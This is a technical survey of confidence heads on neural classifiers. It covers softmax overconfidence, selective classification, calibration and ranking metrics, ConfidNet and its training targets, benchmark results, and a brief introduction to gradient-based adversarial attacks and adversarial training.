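# Confidence heads on neural classifiers: design, calibration and robustness to attack

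## What a confidence head is and how its output is judged

A confidence head is a small neural network attached to a classifier. The classifier picks an answer, such as which of ten kinds of object is in a picture, and the head estimates how likely that answer is to be right, usually as a number between 0 and 1. This estimate is useful when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. A hospital can pass doubtful scans to a doctor, and a self-driving car can rely more on its other sensors. The idea of letting a classifier withhold an answer is much older than deep learning. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, trace it to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957.

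### The classifier and its own confidence

A neural classifier does its work in two stages. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns an input $x$ into features $z = E(x)$, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The last layer or layers turn the features into one score $a_k$ for each class $k$ (the scores are also called logits), and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

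$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The classifier's prediction $f(x)$ is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the softmax confidence. Every classifier already produces this value, so it is the baseline that any confidence head has to beat.

Softmax confidence often isn't the probability of being right, although it looks like it. Part of the problem is its definition, which takes the largest class probability whether or not that class is the correct one. As Corbière and colleagues point out, errors therefore get high values too. With two classes, the confidence can never fall below 0.5, even when the input is impossible to classify.

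Softmax exponentiates the scores, so small additions to them can change the probabilities a great deal, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. For example, if three classes have scores 2, 1 and 0, the softmax confidence is 0.67. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.87.

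Training pushes the scores apart in this way. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once a large network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower that loss by giving the same answers higher probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) offer this explanation for overconfidence in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% but the test loss got worse, because the network's probabilities became less accurate even as its classifications improved.

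Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence on wrong answers averaged 86% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 80% on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and 66% on CIFAR-100. The digit classifier gave random noise 91% confidence. These figures are far too high to be read as probabilities that the answer is correct. But right answers tended to score even higher, so a cut-off on the softmax confidence caught many of the errors. A score can therefore be useless as a probability but quite good at telling errors from correct answers, and much of the argument over confidence heads depends on which of these properties a paper measures.

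### The head and its threshold

A confidence head takes the features as input and ignores the finished class probabilities. In the simplest case it computes

$$s(x) = \sigma\big(h(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $h$ is a small network with one output and the sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes that output into the range from 0 to 1. ConfidNet, the head that Corbière and colleagues built, is a few fully connected layers on top of the classifier's penultimate layer. They trained it to predict the true class probability, though other training targets are possible. Nothing ties $s(x)$ to the class probabilities, so it can drop to 0.02 for an input on which the softmax confidence is 0.9. In the basic design the encoder and the class layers stay frozen, and adding the head changes none of the classifier's answers.

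To act on the score one picks a threshold $\tau$. Classifier and head together then form a selective classifier:

$$(f,s)_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Raising $\tau$ makes the system answer less often and, if the score is good, more accurately. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways of setting the threshold. One can set a maximum error rate and choose the threshold at which the system answers the most inputs, or set a minimum share of inputs to answer and choose the threshold that gives the lowest error rate.

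*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure for choosing a threshold that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the error rate on accepted examples stays within a set ceiling. The procedure takes a labelled sample that the classifier did not train on, sorts it by score, and runs a binary search over thresholds. At each threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and uses that count to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the ceiling, the search tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. On CIFAR-10, with a ceiling of 1% and a permitted 0.1% chance of exceeding it, the classifier answered 78.6% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The network's overall error rate was about 6.5%.

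Geifman and El-Yaniv used softmax confidence as their score, but the procedure uses it only to rank examples, not as a probability. The procedure assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the labelled sample. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran it with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and found that the guarantee held on ordinary test images but began to fail once they corrupted the images.

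### Ranking and calibration

People ask two things of a confidence score. Ranking means that right answers score above wrong ones. Calibration means that the number can be taken at face value: of all the answers with a score of 0.8, 80% are right. In symbols, with $c = 1$ for a correct prediction and $c = 0$ for a wrong one,

$$P(c = 1 \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, argue for treating ranking and calibration as separate tasks, partly because good methods already existed for calibrating a score after the fact. Jaeger and colleagues go further and call them independent requirements. A system that only accepts or rejects needs ranking alone, because someone can set the threshold on labelled data, but a person who uses a displayed score of 0.8 to decide what to do next needs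 that score to be calibrated.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier makes ten predictions, eight right and two wrong. The right ones get confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, and the wrong ones get 0.75 and 0.50.

**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The eight right answers and two errors form 16 pairs. All eight right answers score above the error at 0.50, and five score above the error at 0.75, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. The softmax confidences that Hendrycks and Gimpel found to be inflated had AUROCs of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

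AUROC does not measure how many errors the classifier makes. This is not a problem when all the methods being compared score the same frozen classifier. But a method that retrains the classifier also changes its errors, and Jaeger and colleagues warn that such a method can get a better AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

**Average precision**, with errors as the positive class, treats the head as an error detector. Go through the predictions from the least confident upwards. Precision is the share of errors among those flagged so far, recall is the share of all errors found so far, and

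$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_t (\text{recall}_t - \text{recall}_{t-1}) \cdot \text{precision}_t$$

The first prediction flagged is an error, so precision at that point is 1. The other error is flagged fifth, where precision is 2/5. Each error accounts for half the recall, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. A random score would get about 0.20, the error rate.

Average precision depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. With right answers as positives, the same ten scores have an average precision of 0.95, against 0.80 for a random score. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel was wrong 5% of the time, the area under the precision-recall curve (the quantity that average precision approximates) was 43% with errors as positives and, after rounding, 100% with right answers as positives. Average precision also rises with the error rate, so it is risky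 to use for comparing different classifiers. Jaeger and colleagues observe that it tends to be highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes many mistakes.

**Coverage and selective risk** describe a selective classifier at one threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs answered and selective risk is the error rate among those answered:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i (1-c_i)\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}$$

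Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Answering only when confidence is 0.70 or above keeps seven of the ten predictions, one of them wrong, so coverage is 70% and risk is 1/7, or about 14%. Answering all ten gives a risk of 20%. The gain can be much larger on a real test set. Geifman and colleagues show a CIFAR-100 classifier whose risk drops from about 29% at full coverage to about 6% at half coverage.

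**AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the selective risk over all thresholds, and lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) analyses it as a plain mean with one threshold at each prediction's score. In the example, the risks from the strictest threshold to the loosest are 0 five times, then 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10, and their mean is 0.075. Even a perfect ranking would score 0.031, because both errors must be included by the time coverage is full. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part and call the remainder the excess AURC, which is about 0.043 here.

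Not all errors count alike in this average. An error adds to the risk at every threshold at or below its own score, and it adds more at the strict thresholds, where there are few accepted answers to dilute it. Zhou and colleagues show that on a large population an error carries the weight

$$\alpha = -\ln(1-G)$$

where $G$ is the fraction of predictions that score no higher. At the median score the weight is 0.69, and at the 99th percentile it is 4.6. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) likens this to the inverse focal loss, a training loss that puts extra weight on examples the model is already confident about.

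Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider the weighting excessive. They propose AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by all the inputs, including the rejected ones, and averages the result. If the error at 0.75 had scored 0.99, above everything else, AURC would roughly quadruple from 0.075 to 0.303, while an average of the kind they propose would rise from 0.06 to 0.11. The choice of metric changed the ranking of the methods on five of their six datasets. Whether the heavy weight is a flaw seems to depend on the use, since someone who means to act only on the most confident tenth of answers has good reason to care about errors there.

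When the classifier is fixed, AUROC and AURC usually rank confidence methods in the same order. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, at equal accuracy, one method's ROC curve (the curve whose area is the AUROC) dominates another's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does. If the curves cross, AUROC and AURC can rank the methods differently.

Rounding can also distort the evaluation. A very confident classifier can produce softmax values so close to 1 that the computer stores them as exactly 1, and their order is lost. When Jaeger and colleagues tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, its softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 in the standard 32-bit arithmetic and 0.95 in 64-bit. Comparing a confidence head with the 32-bit version would therefore overstate the head's advantage.

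**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, measures how far the scores are from the observed accuracy. It sorts the predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by score, takes the gap between accuracy and mean score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of predictions in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

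The mean score in the example is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.80, so overall the head is slightly underconfident. With a single bin, the ECE is the difference between them, 0.05. With five bins it is 0.10, and with ten bins it is 0.26, because most bins then hold one or two predictions and an accuracy of 0 or 1 is far from a score like 0.6. Ten predictions are far too few to estimate ECE, but even on large test sets, ECE values are comparable only if the binning is the same.

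**The Brier score** needs no bins. For a head with one output it is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - c_i)^2$$

The example's Brier score is 0.135, and lower is better. The score depends on both ranking and calibration, so you cannot tell from a bad value which of them is poor. Jaeger and colleagues define the Brier score over the full set of class probabilities, and that version cannot be applied to a separate head.

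Halving every score keeps the predictions in the same order but lowers the mean score to 0.375, while accuracy remains 0.80. A head that outputs 0.80 for every input is perfectly calibrated on these ten predictions, but its scores can't be used to rank them.

| Measure | Original scores | Scores halved | Always 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Average precision, errors positive (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
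| AURC (lower is better) | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.200 |
| ECE, five bins (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.135 | 0.321 | 0.160 |

Halving every score makes a threshold of 0.70 reject every answer, but lowering the threshold to 0.35 accepts the same seven answers as before, with the same risk of 1/7. The halved scores mislead only someone who reads them as literal probabilities.

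This kind of miscalibration is easy to repair when labelled data are available. The most common method for softmax outputs is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one constant $T$ chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged. Corbière and colleagues add that it also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, which is true for two classes but not always for more. For example, an input with class scores 0.2, 0 and −20 has a softmax confidence of 0.55, and one with scores 1.4, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.67. With $T = 2$ the confidences become 0.52 and 0.50, which reverses the ranking. A head with a single output avoids the problem, because dividing $h(z)$ by a positive constant never changes the order of the inputs.

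### The vocabulary of attacks

All of these measures assume that nobody is tampering with the inputs. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input, chosen to make a model fail. Its size is limited by a bound $\varepsilon$, most often on the largest change to any single pixel, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Without a bound, an attacker could swap one picture for another, so a robustness figure means little unless it is reported with $\varepsilon$.

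Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a white-box attacker as having complete knowledge of the model, and a black-box attacker as only able to submit inputs and see the predicted labels. A black-box attacker can still compute a perturbation on other models and hope that it also works on the target, as Galil and El-Yaniv do with a group of substitute models.

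Most white-box attacks are gradient-based. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights; an attack holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of full size:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \mathrm{loss}(f(x), y)\big)$$

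where $y$ is the correct label. Stronger attacks take many small steps and pull the result back inside the bound after each one; the standard version is projected gradient descent.

Tiny changes to the pixels can change a head's output a lot because their effects add up. Suppose a head is a weighted sum of the pixel values followed by a sigmoid. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum increases it by about 3.1, enough to take the head's output from 0.50 to 0.96. Real heads are not linear in the pixels, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

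The attacker can choose any loss in the formula to suit their goal. A classic attack raises the classification loss until the label flips. An attack on the confidence uses the head's output instead, and some of these attacks deliberately leave the label unchanged. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against a classifier with a head, it searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier wrong while keeping the head's score high. A head that flags ordinary adversarial examples may still miss those designed to get past it, so a test without an adaptive attack provides little evidence of security.

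The usual defence is adversarial training. At each training step one computes perturbed inputs against the current weights, then updates the weights to do well on those inputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. In practice, a few gradient steps approximate the maximum, so each update takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training has to generate new perturbed inputs for each update, because a network trained on a fixed set can learn to handle that set and remain vulnerable to new ones.

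## Heads trained after the classifier

The simplest way to build a confidence head is to train the classifier, freeze its weights, and then train the head. For each labelled example, the frozen classifier produces features $z$ and class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Comparing the probabilities with the correct label $y$ gives a training target, a number that measures how well the classifier did. The head learns to predict this number from $z$ alone, because the label will not be available when the system is in use. Designs differ mainly in the target and in the loss that measures how far the head's prediction is from it.

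### Possible targets

The most direct choice is the correctness target $c$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The usual loss for it is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[c_i \ln s_i + (1-c_i)\ln(1-s_i)\big]$$

This loss penalizes confident mistakes by the head. If the classifier was wrong, a head output of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.92 and an output of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6.

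The correctness target treats a narrow win and a clear win alike. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed a graded alternative in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*: the true class probability $p_y$, which the head learns by minimizing the squared error

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(s_i - p_{y,i}\big)^2$$

$p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. It equals the softmax confidence when the classifier is right, and is often very low when the classifier is wrong.

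No head can reproduce either target exactly, because inputs with nearly the same features can have different labels. Both losses push the head towards the average target among similar inputs. Suppose the classifier assigns probability 0.9 to its answer and 0.1 to one alternative on some group of similar images, but its answer is right only 60% of the time and the alternative is right the other 40%. A head trained on correctness should learn to output 0.6. One trained on the true class probability should learn 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Either head would correct much of the classifier's overconfidence, provided the features distinguish this group from others.

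The classifier's loss, $-\ln p_y$, is a third possible target. It carries the same information as $p_y$ on a stretched scale. If $p_y$ drops from 0.02 to 0.0002, the loss rises from 3.9 to 8.5, so a head trained with squared error on the loss is penalized heavily for confusing bad errors with terrible ones. That distinction hardly matters when deciding whether to trust an answer.

Corbière and colleagues also tried the ratio $p_y / p_{\hat y}$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $p_{\hat y}$ is therefore the softmax confidence. Every correct prediction gets a ratio of exactly 1 and every error gets less. But an error that the classifier came close to getting right has a ratio just below 1. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, add a penalty that applies only to errors:

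$$t_\alpha = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y = y \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_y}{p_{\hat y} + p_y + \alpha} & \text{if } \hat y \ne y \end{cases} \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

When the classifier is wrong, $p_y$ is smaller than $p_{\hat y}$, and the two add up to at most 1, so $p_y$ is below 1/2. Replacing $p_{\hat y}$ with the smaller $p_y$ shows that the target is below $p_y/(2p_y+\alpha)$. This expression does not decrease as $p_y$ rises, so the target is below its value at $p_y = 1/2$, which is $1/(2(1+\alpha))$, for any number of classes. With $\alpha = 0$, every error therefore gets a target below 0.5, and a larger $\alpha$ lowers the bound.

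The table works out the targets for four invented predictions by a ten-class classifier, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

| | Clear win | Narrow win | Near miss | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Correctness target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True class probability | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Classifier's loss | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 3.91 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
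| Penalised ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

The true class probability is the same for the narrowly correct prediction and the narrowly wrong one. The penalised ratio gives them widely separated targets, but the head still has to distinguish them using features that may be almost identical, so its outputs may not be as well separated.

### How ConfidNet works

ConfidNet is the best-known head of this kind. For image classification, it has five fully connected layers with a sigmoid at the end. For segmentation, where the classifier labels every pixel, it replaces the fully connected layers with convolutions that process one pixel position at a time, and it produces a map of confidence scores.

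The first of three training stages is ordinary classifier training with cross-entropy. In the second, the whole classifier stays frozen while the head learns to predict the true class probability. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) runs this stage for 100 passes through the data at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and keeps the version with the best average precision on validation images.

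The third stage copies the encoder and trains the copy together with the head. The original encoder still feeds the class layers, so the classifier's answers do not change. To keep the copy from drifting too far from the original, the learning rate drops to $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-7}$, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is disabled. This stage makes the head slightly more accurate, but every input must run through both encoders.

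### Two guarantees, and the gap between them

The true class probability has two properties that make it attractive as a target. For a classifier with $K$ classes:

1. If $p_y > 1/2$, the prediction is correct.
2. If $p_y < 1/K$, the prediction is wrong.

If the probability of the correct class, $p_y$, is more than half, the classifier picks that class. The probabilities sum to 1, so the other classes share less than half between them, and each has less than $p_y$.

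The second holds because the $K$ probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$. If $p_y < 1/K$, then $p_y$ is not the largest and the prediction is incorrect.

When $p_y$ is between $1/K$ and $1/2$, the classifier's prediction can be correct or wrong. For example, with ten classes and $p_y = 0.3$, the prediction is correct if seven other classes have 0.1 each, but wrong if one other class has 0.6. With two classes, this range is the single point 0.5, where the classes tie. It runs from 0.1 to 0.5 with ten classes and from 0.01 to 0.5 with 100.

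In practice few predictions seem to fall in that range. Corbière and colleagues ranked a CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions by true class probability, $p_y$, and found very little overlap between the right and wrong ones. They suggest overconfidence as a reason, since a network that puts nearly all its probability on one class has $p_y$ close to 1 when it is right and close to 0 when it is wrong.

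Both guarantees apply to the true class probability itself, not to the head's estimate of it. Corbière shows a street-view photograph of a 3 from a house number, which the classifier read as a 9 with a softmax confidence of 0.93. ConfidNet gave that answer a confidence of 0.74, which was better than 0.93 but still a bad estimate, since a true class probability of 0.74 would have guaranteed that the answer was correct.

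### Results

Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on five image-classification set-ups, including SVHN (digits cropped from street-view photographs), and on CamVid, a set of road scenes for segmentation. All methods scored the same trained classifier. The main measure was average precision with errors as the positive class. The first two columns of figures, in percent, come from the 2019 paper. The other two, from the journal version, are means over five runs, with their spreads.

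| Classifier | Softmax, 2019 | ConfidNet, 2019 | Softmax, five runs | ConfidNet, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70 | 57.37 | 47.25 ± 1.67 | 59.72 ± 1.90 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.05 | 45.89 | 36.08 ± 3.60 | 45.45 ± 3.75 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 48.18 | 50.72 | 46.20 ± 0.50 | 48.64 ± 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.36 | 49.94 | 48.37 ± 0.69 | 53.72 ± 0.55 |
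| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.99 | 73.68 | 71.30 ± 0.41 | 73.55 ± 0.57 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53 | 50.51 | | |

ConfidNet beat softmax confidence in every comparison, but by widely varying amounts. The largest gain in average precision, on MNIST with a one-layer network, also shrank the most when the experiment was repeated, from almost 20 points to about 12. That network is more than 97% accurate, so it makes fewer than about 300 errors on the 10,000 test images, and small changes in how the head ranks those errors can change the average precision a lot. The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are smaller but persisted over five runs.

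The improvements look modest when measured by AUROC. In the 2019 paper, they range from 0.2 to 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10, for example, AUROC rose from 91.5% to 92.1%. Softmax confidence already ranked most pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, so AUROC had little room to rise.

The same experiments also compared ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout and Trust Score. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout switched on after training, runs the classifier 100 times on each input and averages the results. Trust Score compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. ConfidNet had a higher average precision than both in every test, but on CIFAR-100 Monte Carlo dropout had a lower (better) AURC, at 0.101 against 0.108. Averaging 100 runs can change the classifier's answers as well as their confidence, so part of that difference may come from accuracy.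 The excess AURC, which adjusts for the error rate, was nearly equal for the two methods.

Corbière and colleagues also compared targets and losses on CIFAR-10. The true class probability gave an average precision of 49.94, the ratio 48.78, and the correctness target with cross-entropy 47.95. Focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that concentrates on hard examples, gave 47.76, and a loss that directly trains the head to score right answers above wrong ones gave 44.04. All the learned scores except the last were clearly better than softmax confidence, which gave 45.36.

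The heads that scored 49.94 and 47.95 differ in both target and loss. The first was trained on the graded target with squared error, and the second on the correctness target with cross-entropy. The published tables have no head trained on the correctness target with squared error, so they don't isolate the effect of the target. The two heads' AUROCs are also almost equal, at 92.1% and 91.9%. The figures support a small advantage for the head trained on the graded target in finding the least trustworthy answers.

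### The shortage of errors

A head learns to recognize errors from examples of errors, and an accurate classifier makes few. Corbière and colleagues give this as the reason the graded target, the true class probability, helps. Under the correctness target, every correct prediction has the label 1. True class probabilities differ among correct predictions, so the head also learns from these which inputs are difficult for the classifier.

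The shortage is worst on the classifier's own training set, which a large network may have nearly memorized. Its confidence there is also higher than it will be on new inputs. The natural remedy is to train the head on labelled examples that the classifier has never trained on. Corbière and colleagues tried this by setting aside 10% of the training data, with these results for average precision on errors, in percent:

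| Classifier | Softmax | Head trained on the training set | Head trained on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70 | 57.34 | 33.41 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.05 | 43.94 | 34.22 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 48.18 | 50.72 | 47.96 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.36 | 49.94 | 48.93 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.99 | 73.68 | 73.85 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53 | 50.28 | 50.15 |

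On all three digit tests, the head trained on held-out data did worse than softmax confidence, which needs no extra training, because the held-out data gave the head few errors to learn from. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the split leaves 54,000 for training and 6,000 held out. A classifier that is 98% accurate on both parts makes about 1,080 errors on the first and 120 on the second. Each held-out error would have to be far more useful for training the head to make up for the smaller number.

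CIFAR-100 is different because the classifier was 95.56% accurate on its 45,000 training images and 65.96% accurate on the 5,000 held-out ones. It therefore made about 2,000 errors on the training images and 1,700 on the held-out ones, and the held-out errors were the kind it makes on new images.

Even so, the benefit on CIFAR-100 was only 0.17 points. Over five runs, Corbière and colleagues report 73.55 (spread 0.57) for the training set and 73.82 (spread 0.76) for held-out data, so there is no real difference. The experiment shows that held-out data stops doing harm only when the classifier is much less accurate on new data than on its training data and the held-out set is large enough to contain many errors. A larger held-out set might give a clear gain, but the classifier can't train on labelled images reserved for the head.

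In preliminary experiments, Corbière gave errors more weight in the loss, with both squared error and cross-entropy, but it did not help. He suggests creating errors instead, by adding adversarial perturbations to the training images or by blending images together. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes later methods that train models on synthetic failures.

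### Newer targets and ways of balancing the data

The strongest recent claims for a new target come from music classification. Singh and colleagues trained a network to recognize twelve ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, in 30-second clips from concert recordings. It made about one error for every eight correct predictions. They froze the network, attached a two-layer head and trained the head on each target in turn. They then repeated the training with about 20 errors in every batch of 64 examples, which meant using each error several times for each pass through the correct predictions. They also weighted examples to compensate for classes with few errors.

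A second test used a network that labels vocal ornaments moment by moment, with the same settings as for the ragas. That network made about one error for every two correct predictions. The table gives average precision on errors, in percent.

| Score or target | Ragas, ordinary batches | Ragas, balanced batches | Ornaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (no head) | 50.59 | | 43.34 |
| True class probability | 25.35 | 83.13 | 76.62 |
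| Ratio | 32.64 | 76.01 | 71.21 |
| Correctness, cross-entropy | 25.92 | | 81.58 |
| Penalised ratio | 74.30 | 95.96 | 86.01 |

The penalised ratio did best in every column, but balancing the batches mattered even more for the other targets. Balancing raised the score for the true class probability target from 25 to 83, and without it three of the four heads were much worse than softmax confidence. The gap between targets shrank once every batch contained enough errors.

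These results need some caution. Duplicating errors in the training data lowered the penalised ratio's score from 74 to 30, while balanced batches raised it to 96. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, but balanced batches also show the head each error many times, and it is not obvious why they should escape the same problem. Average precision also varied irregularly with $\alpha$. It was 88 at $\alpha = 0$, peaked at 96 at $\alpha = 1/12$, fell to 87 at 0.5 and rose to 90 at 5. The ornament test, which involved no further tuning, is probably the better guide to what the new target adds. In that test, the new target scored about 4 points higher than the correctness target and 9 points higher than the true class probability.

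A head can also fail when the data change. When Singh and colleagues tested the raga classifier and its head on another collection of recordings, the head's average precision was 40, against 60 for softmax confidence. Fine-tuning the head on 5% of the new collection's labelled training examples raised its average precision to 98. The classifier stayed frozen, so a head may need new labels even when its classifier is unchanged.

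The correctness target has returned to favour for models that match images with text. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, built a head for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. Their head reads the features of the image, those of the winning description, and a weighted mixture of all the candidate descriptions. The mixture tells the head which alternatives were close, such as a husky and a similar breed of dog. The head learns to predict errors with a cross-entropy loss that multiplies each error's contribution by

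$$w = \ln\left(1 + \frac{\text{correct predictions in the batch}}{\text{errors in the batch}}\right)$$

In a batch with 90 correct predictions and 10 errors, $w$ is 2.3, so the errors together count as much as 23 correct predictions. The logarithm keeps the correction mild, but any such weighting pushes the head's output away from the true probability of an error.

Lafon and colleagues report that predicting this target consistently worked better than predicting the model's loss. They also object to loss prediction on practical grounds, because CLIP's training loss depends on the other images and captions in the batch, and someone using a finished model may not know which loss it was trained with. These problems do not affect the true class probability, which requires only the class probabilities and a label. Nicolas Thome co-authored both this work and ConfidNet.

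The correctness target did worse than the true class probability on CIFAR-10 but better on the vocal ornaments. One explanation is that a graded target matters most when errors are scarce. CLIP also fits this explanation, since it was not trained on the head's examples in the usual way and makes errors on them at its normal rate. CamVid does not fit, because the true class probability scored 50.51 there and the correctness target 48.96, even though every pixel counts as an example and errors are therefore plentiful. The ratio had the highest score on CamVid, 51.35, although it trailed on CIFAR-10.

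For language models, the head often reads a frozen model's hidden states after the model has written out its reasoning, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) replaces the 0-or-1 label with a soft target derived from cross-validation accuracy. The motive is similar to ConfidNet's, but the target comes from measured accuracy rather than the model's class probabilities.

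*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all help to predict correctness, so a head trained on final-answer labels can score well without detecting any error in the reasoning. The heads in that study missed errors, giving wrong answers a score of 0.5 or more, more often on problems beyond the model's ability than on near misses. The study also trained heads on how often repeated attempts succeeded, which gives wrong answers a graded target.

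When a model acts over time, the designer must also decide which steps to label as failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compares several labelling rules for a head on a robot-control model. Labelling every step before the failure as positive worked best in nearly every setting. On one benchmark, the other rules, such as labelling only a short window before the failure or every step of the failed attempt, reduced the area under the detection curve by 24% to 50% relative to the best rule.

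### Learning to imitate a costlier method

A head can also learn to predict the output of a slower uncertainty method. This avoids the shortage of classifier errors to train on, because the slower method provides a target for every input, labelled or not.

Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *FoMo-X*, did this for a model that detects outliers in tables of data. The model takes a set of normal rows and a new row, and estimates the probability that the new row is an outlier. To get the target, they ran the frozen model ten times with dropout on and computed the standard deviation $u$ of the ten probabilities. A large $u$ means that the answer depends heavily on which units happen to be switched off. The head has one hidden layer of 512 units and minimizes the absolute error

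$$\big|\,h(z) - \ln(u + 10^{-6})\,\big|$$

The logarithm is useful because $u$ varies over several orders of magnitude, and the largest values would otherwise dominate training. The small constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

Klüttermann and colleagues trained the head on 400,000 synthetic datasets, which took 18 hours on one graphics processor. On new synthetic data, its ranking of inputs correlated nearly 99% with the ranking by dropout, and on most of 47 real datasets the correlation was at least 90%. The head needs one run of the model instead of ten and adds less than 1% to the running time.

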